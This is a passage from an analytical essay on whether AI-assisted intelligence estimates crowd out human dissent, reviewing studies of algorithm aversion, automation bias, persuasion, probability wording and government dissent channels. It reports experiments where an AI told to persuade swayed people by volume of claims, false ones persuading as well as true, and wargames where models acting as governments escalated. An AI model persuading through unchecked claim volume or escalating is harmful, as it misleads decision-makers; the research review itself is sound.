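The paper's statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives almost the same results, 18.2 and 8.3 percent. These are better estimates of how often wrong AI advice misled people, but they are still too low as a measure of how persuasive the advice was, because some people had already given the wrong answer and had no reason to switch.

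The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials in both groups, and concludes that people are much more likely to reject good advice from an AI than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the paper counts a person as averse whenever the AI was right and she didn't switch, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the measure can't go much above 50 percent, and a group that answered every round correctly would reach that limit without distrusting the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that someone who keeps her first answer may be confident in it without distrusting the AI.

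It is also unclear whether military training made the cadets more careful. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores and AI background. But the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were also more sceptical about AI. Those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

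Neither aircraft study supports the idea that people give advice much extra weight because it comes from a machine. The rates at which people followed wrong AI advice can't show whether they do, because the paper gives no matching figures for wrong human advice. Yaniv's students moved about a quarter of the way toward advice from other students, and people may follow wrong AI advice for the same ordinary reasons.

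### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions closer to a leader's. The researchers built a close replica of a real *decision-support system*, software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets, and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

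In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same work, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but the gap disappeared when they got more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, which he thinks legal scholars have too often assumed without testing. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

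These results call for caution because refusing a recommendation in this experiment also meant refusing to kill people. Someone who is unsure about a recommendation and expects civilian deaths can reasonably want better evidence, and may think a human officer's word provides it. People showed aversion in the strict sense, giving the machine too little weight, if it was as accurate as the officers, but preferring the officers was sensible if they were more accurate.

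The result probably applies best to a leader's most violent options. The leader in the invented crisis might hesitate to order a first strike based on a model's 80 percent estimate, and the cell's dissent would then reach someone already looking for reasons to wait. She might accept the same estimate without much thought when ordering a defensive alert. But the Israeli participants knew that the recommendation came from a machine, and a leader who reads an estimate under senior officials' names may not know that a machine was involved.

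The effect of detail is less encouraging for the cell. If people distrust a machine mainly because they cannot see how it reached its answer, a language model can supply an explanation in seconds. The estimate in the invented crisis came with a map and a table of warning signs. But explanations don't necessarily make readers better at spotting mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs get people to verify a system's output themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

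Experiments don't settle how people behave in a real war. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected fighters, described officers approving its suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong, and that officers' use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence their commanders had decided to accept. In that case, the officers' trust in the machine mattered less than the rule they worked under. A leader's staff could have a similar rule, for example that the joint estimate goes into her folder and anything that contradicts it waits for the next meeting. The cell's note would then arrive late even if nobody was biased toward machines.

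### Senior officers and strategic decisions

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions, such as those leaders face when a crisis escalates, rather than the tactical ones made by cadets and soldiers who approve strikes. He used a *conjoint* experiment, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had some human control, served nonlethal purposes and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed the risks to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success.

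These officers are close to the people who advise a head of government, and their answers don't suggest that they defer to machines automatically. However, Lushenko measured what officers thought they would trust and did not give them advice to accept or reject. Officers who value human control in a survey may still skim a draft when they are tired.

Lushenko also mentions two considerations that could influence a leader in opposite directions. One is that she could lose office if a war goes badly after she has followed a machine's recommendation, which is a reason to want human judgment behind her decision. The Australian Army Research Centre describes an opposite worry among pessimists about military AI, that people will be less careful if they can blame a machine when things go wrong. The other consideration is that people sometimes trust a system because they see others relying on it.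 A leader who knows nothing else about the model behind an estimate may trust it because her intelligence chief uses it every day.

### Labels on written text

In the aircraft studies, the label applied to a one-word recommendation, whereas an estimate is several pages of argument. Studies of labelled text come mostly from news and advertising. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) asked nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain to rate news headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Altay and Gilardi found that people were sceptical because they assumed an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

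That explanation matters for a model-assisted estimate, which officials have checked and approved. A label that mentions both the model and the officials might not lower the reader's trust much, since it shows that humans supervised the work. A leader might even trust the estimate more than a purely human or purely automated one, because it seems to combine the model's reach with the officials' judgment. The headline study didn't test this.

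Labels can also change how people see human work. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline had professional writers and ChatGPT produce advertisements and campaign messages, some of them in collaboration. Readers who didn't know the source rated the AI's texts higher than the human experts'. Telling readers the source narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. Almost all of the change came from the human texts, which readers rated higher once they knew an expert had written them. Knowing that AI was involved made no difference to their ratings of its work.

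If leaders react similarly, telling them that human experts wrote the dissent could help the cell a little, while telling them that a model helped with the estimate would do the estimate little harm. But readers in this study were judging the quality of an advertisement, which has little in common with judging whether missiles are about to launch. A leader may also see an estimate signed by her intelligence chief as the work of human experts, in which case the cell's label would give its dissent no special status.

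The best evidence that advice gains weight by coming from a machine is in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) by Logg, Minson and Moore. Like Yaniv, they used the weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward an adviser. Participants made numerical estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become, and gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. The preference persisted when participants saw both sources side by side, which is closer than the aircraft task to the situation of a leader with two documents on her desk.

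But the preference weakened among people with forecasting expertise, and when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate. A leader who has already made up her mind, or who has spent her career in foreign affairs, might therefore give a machine too little weight. The estimates were also mostly about subjects on which people have no strong opinions and expect a computer to have better data. But many leaders trust their own judgment about whether a neighbouring government intends to attack, as Reagan trusted his about Gorbachev.

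### A good record

The cadets' response to stated testing suggests that a model-assisted estimate could also gain weight from evidence that the models are reliable. If leaders respond to such evidence, the models' record in forecasting contests should win them some trust, and a leader who favoured the estimate for that reason would often be right.

A claim that an adviser is well tested does not show how accurate it is, though. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers varied the correctness of the advice separately, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. The cadets still switched almost twice as often for an adviser with that description. They responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the information was useless. An agency could gain the same advantage by calling its model "extensively evaluated", without showing how the model did on questions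 like the one the leader faces, such as whether an opponent's exercise is cover for an attack.

In the larger survey, telling people that an adviser had been tested mattered less. Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model suggests that it increased switching by under two percentage points for both kinds of adviser. It made a substantial difference mainly to people who already trusted AI in general, and very little to those who did not. Leaders may therefore ignore a model's good record if they distrust AI, or accept a vague assurance if they like it.

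Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After forty correct summaries, an analyst has little reason to check the forty-first against the original reports. Skipping the check usually does no harm, but the more reliable the model becomes, the less likely anyone is to catch the rare summary that leaves out the missing vehicles.

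Machine advice can also lose weight after a visible failure. Horowitz and Kahn note that distrust increases once a system has failed, even if it is normally very reliable, which fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found. A leader who remembers one embarrassing false alarm from a model might for months give the cell more weight than it deserves. The weight of a dissent would then depend on the reader's latest experience of the technology, regardless of the dissent's quality.

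The unaided cell may be new, rarely produce a judgment, and have no scores. To a reader who cares about testing, it then looks like the adviser who is "still undergoing testing", for whom the cadets switched about half as often. Scoring the cell's judgments in ordinary times would address this better than describing its members as experienced, and would also show whether leaders should listen to it.

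### How large a machine's advantage would have to be

The original premise that people give advice more weight when it comes from a machine is too general. Ordinary people sometimes favour algorithms for numerical estimates. In the military experiments, labelling advice as human or machine made almost no difference to cadets, and Israeli personnel preferred human officers when civilian lives were at stake. A leader who knew that a model had helped with an estimate might trust the estimate a little more, a little less or about the same.

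Suppose advice does gain weight by coming from a machine. A leader starts at 50 percent, gives the estimate's 80 percent a weight of 0.3, then gives the cell's 30 percent a weight of 0.2, and ends at about 53 percent. If the estimate's weight rises to 0.4 because a machine helped to write it, she ends at about 56 percent. These weights are invented, but with them the machine's extra weight moves her final answer by less than three percentage points. When the leader instead adopted whichever document came first as her own view, changing the order moved her answer by 30 points. The extra weight would change her decision only if her threshold fell between the two results.

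The effect could be larger among the analysts who accept the model's draft. They know a machine wrote it, use the tool every day and have little time to check the draft, all of which make automation bias more likely. Once officials have put their names to the draft, the leader sees it as their work, so any aversion to machine advice no longer makes the leader cautious.

Readers may scrutinize an assessment less when they believe humans were involved in producing it. Christopher Whyte's *Learning to Trust Skynet* (2023) reports experiments on decisions in cyber conflict. Technical expertise helped respondents judge how useful and credible an input was, but it helped less when they thought humans were involved in the process. They also became more willing to act on less information. A leader who reads that senior officials reviewed an estimate could likewise scrutinize it less, even if the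 officials spent only twenty minutes on a finished draft.

The evidence for this argument is indirect, because the experiments gave people one adviser at a time or asked them to estimate simple quantities. The closest match to a leader with two conflicting assessments is Logg and colleagues' experiment in which participants saw two sources side by side, but it had no institutional setting, the sources gave no reasons, and there were no stakes.

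A leader who has no opinion of machines could still favor the AI-assisted assessment if the model's help made it clearer and she takes the clearer document to be the more accurate one.

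## Whether polish is mistaken for accuracy

"Polish" can mean at least four features of a text: how easy it is to read, how much material it contains, how sure it sounds and whether it gives exact numbers. Readers could take any of these as a sign of accuracy, and a language model can supply them all in seconds whether or not the analysis is sound. In the invented crisis, the model-assisted estimate is easier to read than the cell's note and contains more material. It has four pages, a map and a table, while the note is a page and a half long. Both documents give exact numbers, one 80 percent and the other 30.

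Readers can reasonably use these cues, because people who understand a subject can often explain it clearly, and an assessment with good evidence has more to report. A feature would support the premise only if it raised readers' trust without helping them recognise which texts are right.

### Ease of reading

The best-established finding about fluency is that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to take in. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Earlier reviews put the effect at about half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

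If several agencies use the same model to draft their assessments, the leader may read the same sentence about the launchers five times before she reads once that the support vehicles are missing. The repetition could make the sentence feel truer to her, even if she knows that one model wrote all five versions. Believing repeated statements more usually serves people well. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that this habit makes beliefs more accurate when the source is credible. A leader's intelligence services are mostly credible, so the habit would mislead her mainly when they repeat a mistake.

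The evidence that clear presentation has a similar effect is much weaker. Several studies had found that people judged statements truer when strong colour contrast made them easy to read. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. A pooled analysis with the published studies suggested the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. In a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried twice to replicate the finding that concretely worded statements feel truer than abstract ones, and neither experiment showed an effect large enough to matter by the thesis's own standard.

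A related idea, that people judge by how easily examples come to mind, is also in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could explain all 200 significant findings that support the idea. The blog is a persistent critic of social psychology, but the only registered replication, which found no effect, supports its doubts.

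The cell's cramped prose probably won't help or hurt it much. In an earlier experiment, people solved more trick maths problems when the problems were printed in a hard-to-read font, which suggested that such text might make readers slow down and think. But *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Bad organisation would still hurt the cell, because a leader who can't follow the argument about the vehicles can't weigh it.

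Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found that repeating a statement increased belief in it less when participants had been warned. With or without a warning, participants also found unfamiliar statements more believable among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones. An estimate that opens with a page of facts the leader knows are right, such as the names of the bases and the date of the last exercise, might in the same way make a doubtful inference on page three more believable.

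Expertise seems to protect people from the effects of repetition less than one would expect. Researchers writing for USC Dornsife note that being smarter or more rational doesn't prevent repetition from influencing people. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) cites a finding by Fazio and colleagues that repetition raises belief even among people who should know better from prior knowledge.

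### Length and the number of claims

The evidence on length comes from experiments with language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a question, a model's answer and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the experiment tested how readers judge text.

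In the part that varied length, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. Bare answers had about 9 words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Short explanations added a reason and had roughly 24 to 34 words, while long ones had 64 to 115. People trusted short explanations more than bare answers, and long ones most.

The longer explanations did not help readers spot mistakes. The researchers measured the chance that readers rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, which is effectively the same. These readers were not experts, and on the multiple-choice questions they went along with the model's answer 82 percent of the time. A leader knows more about foreign affairs than they did, but she is in much the same position when judging what a satellite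 photograph of a missile base shows.

A larger set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared human and AI persuaders. The 6,923 participants held typed conversations with a person or an AI, without being told which. In three of the four studies, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

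The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

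The AI's advantage seems to have come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 with the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, and false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

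Some of the results fit this explanation less well. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. They were then as persuasive as a limited AI that made about 12, so they must have had some other strength. The limits also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together, and a slower reply gives the other person more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, or making more claims may raise the chance that one suits the listener.

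The effect should be weaker for a model-assisted estimate than in these conversations. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and it could respond to whatever the other person wrote, while a document can't answer a leader's objections. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, falling from 7.0 points near the bottom of the range for knowledge to 5.4 near the top.

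The AI also changed what people did. In the fourth study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. Donating part of a small bonus is a much less serious decision than ordering a first strike. Most of the change in opinion faded, but over months, and a leader in a crisis decides within hours.

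### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded, beginning them with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose strongly with each step. Readers took the wording at face value, which is reasonable if it reflects how likely the answer is to be right.

By default, the models' explanations left out useful information about how likely the answers were to be right. A model assigns a probability to each answer internally, and those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring between 0.75 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Readers who saw the ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. Among cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at judging whether the answers were right, though they did not get more questions right themselves.

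Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that emphatic language explained the AI's success. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. This does not contradict the other experiment, because a reader can use "I am sure that the answer is A" to judge how far to rely on that answer, while a word like "absolutely" only adds force. The first kind of statement is the one that matters in an estimate, where analysts have to attach a level of confidence to each main judgment.

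People can remove doubt from a text without AI, as they did in the CIA's public white paper on Iraq. A model could do the same by accident if an official asked for a tighter summary and didn't compare it with the longer draft. Analysts in the human-only cell may instead lose influence by stating their doubts. If they honestly write "we think it more likely than not that this is an exercise, but cannot exclude an attack", the leader may give their view less weight. She would be right to do so if the evidence justified the confidence of the AI-assisted assessment, but she can't tell from the wording whether it did.

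### Numbers in place of words

Intelligence agencies have long worried that exact probabilities look more scientific than they are. According to a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's stability, precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers around the rank of colonel, and on members of the public.

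Participants read about a proposed action, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported it and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. Half saw the chances in words and half in percentages. For example, analysts either thought it "likely" that the hostages were in the compound or put the chance at 65 percent.

People who saw numbers were, if anything, more cautious, whereas a false sense of rigour should have made them bolder. Among 199 officials at Air University, who read only the hostage story, average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and the wish to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The public became more cautious too. But among 208 officials at the National War College, who also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces, support fell by only 0.10 overall, which could easily be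 chance. The middle version of the hostage story lowered support by almost a full point there too, so the effect on officials is well supported for that story and close to zero for the other two.

The verbal and numerical versions of the hostage story may also have presented different odds. Friedman and colleagues cite a review by Mosteller and Youtz, which found that people usually take "likely" to mean about 69 percent, "very likely" 85 and "unlikely" 16. The numerical version gave 65, 80 and 35. On the usual readings, the chance of finding the hostages and getting them out alive would be 0.69 × 0.85, or 59 percent, compared with 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent, in the numerical version. The risk to civilians would seem less than half the stated figure. Participants did see a scale that ordered the terms, which may have brought their readings closer to the numbers. Still, some of the extra caution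 among participants given numbers may have come from learning that the odds were worse than the words suggested. That would be a good reason to use numbers, and it wouldn't show a bias against them.

People who had to produce the numbers had more trouble with them. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, including one about whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had error scores 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference, and among the better half there was no reliable gap. So when the cell writes "30 percent" instead of "unlikely", the main danger is that its own analysts overstate their certainty. Training may reduce that danger, since Friedman found in his later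 study of 1,894 national security officials that two minutes of instruction significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

Precision can deserve some weight. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the coarse categories analysts use made them less accurate. Leaders don't always defer to a high number. President Obama's lead analyst was at least 90 percent sure of bin Laden's location, but Obama told a television interviewer that it was "still a 55-45 situation", according to KUNC.

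### Scenarios that look too coherent to question

The boldest claim about polish, from recent academic writing on nuclear crises, is that leaders come to treat AI-generated scenarios as forecasts rather than possibilities to explore, because the scenarios are so finished and consistent. These scenarios, termed "synthetic foresight", simulate what an adversary may do next, with maps, moving images and a probability for each path. According to this argument, unlikely routes to nuclear war then come to seem normal, and an ambiguous move by the other side looks like proof of hostile intent. Each government may react to its own AI's scenarios in ways that seem to confirm the other's.

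The argument's main illustrations are two fictional crises that its proponent wrote with the help of language models. In one, set in the Taiwan Strait in 2028, an American system reports an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. Two officers suggest that the Chinese movements could be a drill or a signal, but the admiral overrules them because time is short. The Chinese system interprets the American alert as preparation for an attack, and the confidence of both systems rises. The scene is plausible, but the writer decided whether the admiral would listen. It is meant to illustrate a mechanism rather than predict events, which is a legitimate use of fiction.

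The argument also draws on research, including work on automation bias and on wargames in which language models acting as governments repeatedly escalated. The wargames are evidence of what models choose, but they don't show how a human leader reacts to reading a model's scenario. Other scholars think a machine's detached analysis could help leaders understand an adversary and hold back.

An article published by the Lowy Institute makes a similar case through another fictional story. Officials treat a system's 92 percent confidence score as a fact, staff trim the caveats to meet the demand for speed, and dissent comes to be seen as delay. Years later, investigators find that the score came from wrongly matching unrelated data. The article defends fiction as a way to practice asking questions that come up too late in real crises, and it presents no data.

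The closest thing to direct evidence points against polish being mistaken for accuracy. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. The experts did not accept its advice. They wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they compared its answers with those of the people in the room, making the AI "just another voice in the process".

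That was a workshop with nothing at stake, and the participants worried about the opposite outcome too. One compared having the AI in the meeting to seating Henry Kissinger at the table, since a junior analyst might hesitate to contradict him. The experts also knew they were dealing with an AI, so they asked the questions people ask about a machine. A leader who receives four polished pages under her intelligence chief's name may not think to ask those questions.

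### House style, visible effort and the briefer

Polish may matter less in government than in the laboratory because leaders see so much of it. Intelligence agencies edit their products to a common style, including the words for probability. Friedman and colleagues reproduce three sets of these rules, and the one from the Defense Intelligence Agency lists 34 terms and bans percentages. A leader who has read polished estimates every morning for years has had many chances to see them turn out wrong. The majority can also win with a clumsy text, as it did in the aluminum tubes case.

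House style does more to even out how easy the assessments are to read than how much material they contain. An editor can fix the cell's repeated paragraph in minutes but can't give six people the findings of several hundred reports. The assisted estimate would still contain more material under any style guide.

Readers may also value work more when they think it took effort. In 2004, the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues told people that a poem, a painting or a suit of armour had taken more or less time to make, and people rated the same object higher when they thought it had taken longer. A later attempt to repeat the experiments had mixed results. If leaders think this way, they might rate a note more highly because six people spent three hours writing it by hand. Polish should also become a weaker sign of effort, because a clean, detailed report that once took days may now require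 only access to a model. A leader who understands this would stop treating presentation as a sign of care, but no experiment appears to have tested whether readers make that adjustment.

Leaders also receive much of their intelligence in oral briefings, where they don't see the written text and respond to a person whose judgment they may have known for years. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results cover typed conversations between strangers and may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. They also note that other studies have found video only slightly more persuasive than text, so the medium alone may not matter much.

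The limit on speed probably matters more. Nobody can speak 294 words in under a second, and the AI lost its lead when it had to communicate at a human pace. If the briefer for the estimate and the briefer for the cell each had ten minutes, they could make roughly the same number of claims. But the briefer for the estimate may be the only one in the room, and may have learned the subject from the model-assisted draft.

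### How far the third premise holds

The strongest evidence of undeserved weight is for the amount of material, meaning length and the number of factual claims. In two quite different experiments, more material made people trust or agree more, with no sign that they could tell accurate content from inaccurate. The next strongest evidence is for confident wording, which sways readers strongly but is a problem only when a draft sounds surer than the evidence allows. The evidence for ease of reading is weak, except when the ease comes from repetition. Exact numbers, if they have any effect, seem to make readers more careful.

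The third premise should therefore say that readers mistake quantity for accuracy. This version fits the cell well, because the cell's main weakness is that a few people working without a model can't match the volume of an assisted estimate. It also fits any small group of dissenters facing a large staff, and did before language models existed. The model makes the difference in volume larger and produces it within the first hour.

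The effect on a leader's decision may still be modest. In the persuasion experiments, the unrestricted AI made roughly three times as many claims as the restricted one and moved people about 13.9 points instead of 9.7, or 43 percent more. If the same advantage raised the weight a leader gives the assisted estimate from 0.3 to 0.43, the leader in the earlier example, who started at 50 percent and read the estimate before the cell's note, would end at about 56 percent instead of 53. Applying a result about British policy opinions to the odds of a missile attack is a guess, but it suggests that the number of claims in the estimate would reduce the cell's influence far less than reaching the leader after she has adopted the estimate's view as her own.

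## Routes that carry dissent to decision-makers

In the examples so far, dissents lost more influence by arriving second than by opposing an assessment that was longer or carried a machine's name. How soon a dissent arrives and whether anyone has to respond depend largely on its *route*, the rules for who may dissent, who must receive the dissent and who must answer it. Governments have often created such routes after a failure, and most of them suit disputes that run for months.

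### Dissent that travels with the estimate

A dissent box in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) goes wherever the estimate goes, so a president or senator who receives the majority view also receives the objection. But only agencies can use the box. A human-only cell inside the CIA could use it only if the CIA's director dissented from an estimate that his own officers had helped to write. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, could sponsor a cell more easily, because it represents itself when the agencies meet. Nobody has to reply to the dissent, and the writers' main protection is that they write under their agency's name. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, still exists in 2026, with fewer staff and, by some accounts, less cooperation from the CIA.

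A broader rule, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies to all the agencies' analysis, including crisis reports and daily briefs. The directive, which contains the nine tradecraft standards, requires that significant differences in judgment, for example between two analytic offices, be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read intelligence. This comes close to a right to have the leader told about a dissent. But the duty falls on the people who write the main assessment, and they decide which differences are significant. A vague word like "some", which the CIA used in its September 2002 paper on the tubes, might satisfy the rule. An agency could strengthen a cell's claim by making the cell a separate analytic office.

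An analyst who thinks her superiors have distorted an assessment can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who handles complaints about bias and politicisation. She must first try her own agency's procedures, unless she believes they would expose her. The ombuds keeps the complaint confidential, except in cases such as serious misconduct, and can arbitrate, recommend changes or open an inquiry. The directive that describes this process, which ODNI still publishes and has amended since 2015, sets no deadlines and does not require the ombuds to pass her judgment on to a leader.

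Good tradecraft and accuracy also do not always go together. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. An unaided cell has reason to doubt all three. Its hurried note could score poorly on sourcing and visual presentation and still be right about the missing vehicles, while a language model can easily write text that fits a checklist.

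Section 1017 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, the 2004 law that created ODNI, told the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "red-team analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the act also requires someone to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of politics. Section 1017 makes agencies challenge their own work, but it doesn't give a dissenting analyst a right to a hearing. It also doesn't name a reader outside the agencies, require a reply or address reprisals. The phrase "as appropriate" lets agencies decide when a challenge is worthwhile, and they publish little about how they now apply it.

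### Offices whose job is to disagree

George Tenet set up the CIA's Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and wanted it to make senior officials uncomfortable. A small team of analysts writes short, speculative papers for those officials. One from 2010, which WikiLeaks published, was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The agency picks the members, so an analyst elsewhere can't simply send her objection through the cell, and officials don't have to reply to its papers. The papers are openly meant to provoke, so nobody has to take them as the analysts' own beliefs. This protects the analysts, but it also gives busy officials an excuse to put the papers aside. The CIA does not publish the cell's rules, and it is unclear whether the cell still operates in 2026.

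After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created an office with more direct access to decision-makers. It is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described it in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers, who are experienced and respected by other analysts, write papers against the division's assessments and examine dangers that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Their memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, though Kuperwasser mentions no duty to reply. He says that any analyst also has the right to write a "different opinion" memo against their own department, without criticism from senior officers.

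These arrangements did not prevent another surprise in October 2023. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. A colonel in the Gaza division called the scenario imaginary. Her warning stalled with him, much as Lieutenant Siman-Tov's papers had stalled with his superior fifty years earlier. Allowing analysts to write memos does little to help unless they also have a right to have someone senior receive them. The Israeli office's current size and powers are not public.

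### Routes with a duty to answer

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reviews dissent procedures at six US agencies. It distinguishes channels that report a dissent to leaders from channels that resolve it. Its main example of reporting is the State Department's Dissent Channel, and a main example of resolution is the procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power.

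AFSA's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from the diplomats' professional association, traces the right to dissent to a bulletin of February 1971, during the Vietnam War. State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), an older version of the governing rules, opens the channel to American employees of the department and of the foreign aid agency USAID, but not to contractors or foreign staff. A message needs no superior's clearance, and an ambassador who receives one must authorise its prompt transmission even if she disagrees with it. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house think tank, must copy it immediately to the secretary and several other senior officials. The staff's director then has two working days to acknowledge it and normally 30 to 60 to give a substantive reply. Anyone who retaliates is subject to discipline, and performance reviews may not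 mention a dissent negatively. Congressional Research Service (2017) gives the same deadlines.

The Dissent Channel still formally exists, and the State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a rule revised on 2 September, mentions it and exempts it from review. But people may not feel safe using it. AlterNet, relaying a Politico report, describes pervasive fear at many posts about voicing even basic policy disagreements. The office that must answer a dissent can also be led by someone who made the disputed policy. According to International Business Times UK's *Six Senior State Department Officials Leave* (2026), the department removed its policy planning chief, Jeremy Lewin, in late October 2026. Lewin had played a major part in dismantling USAID, a move that ten officers had opposed in a Dissent Channel cable.

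The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits that cable with prompting congressional inquiries, but the government dismantled the agency anyway. This is fairly typical of the channel. The journal wrote in an earlier issue that strong dissents may not have changed policy at the time but influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later, which would be too late for the leader in the invented crisis. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent led to change. One was a 2013 message from the diplomat David Holmes about overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan, which reportedly reached the secretary of state and led the department to reconsider how it organised the work.

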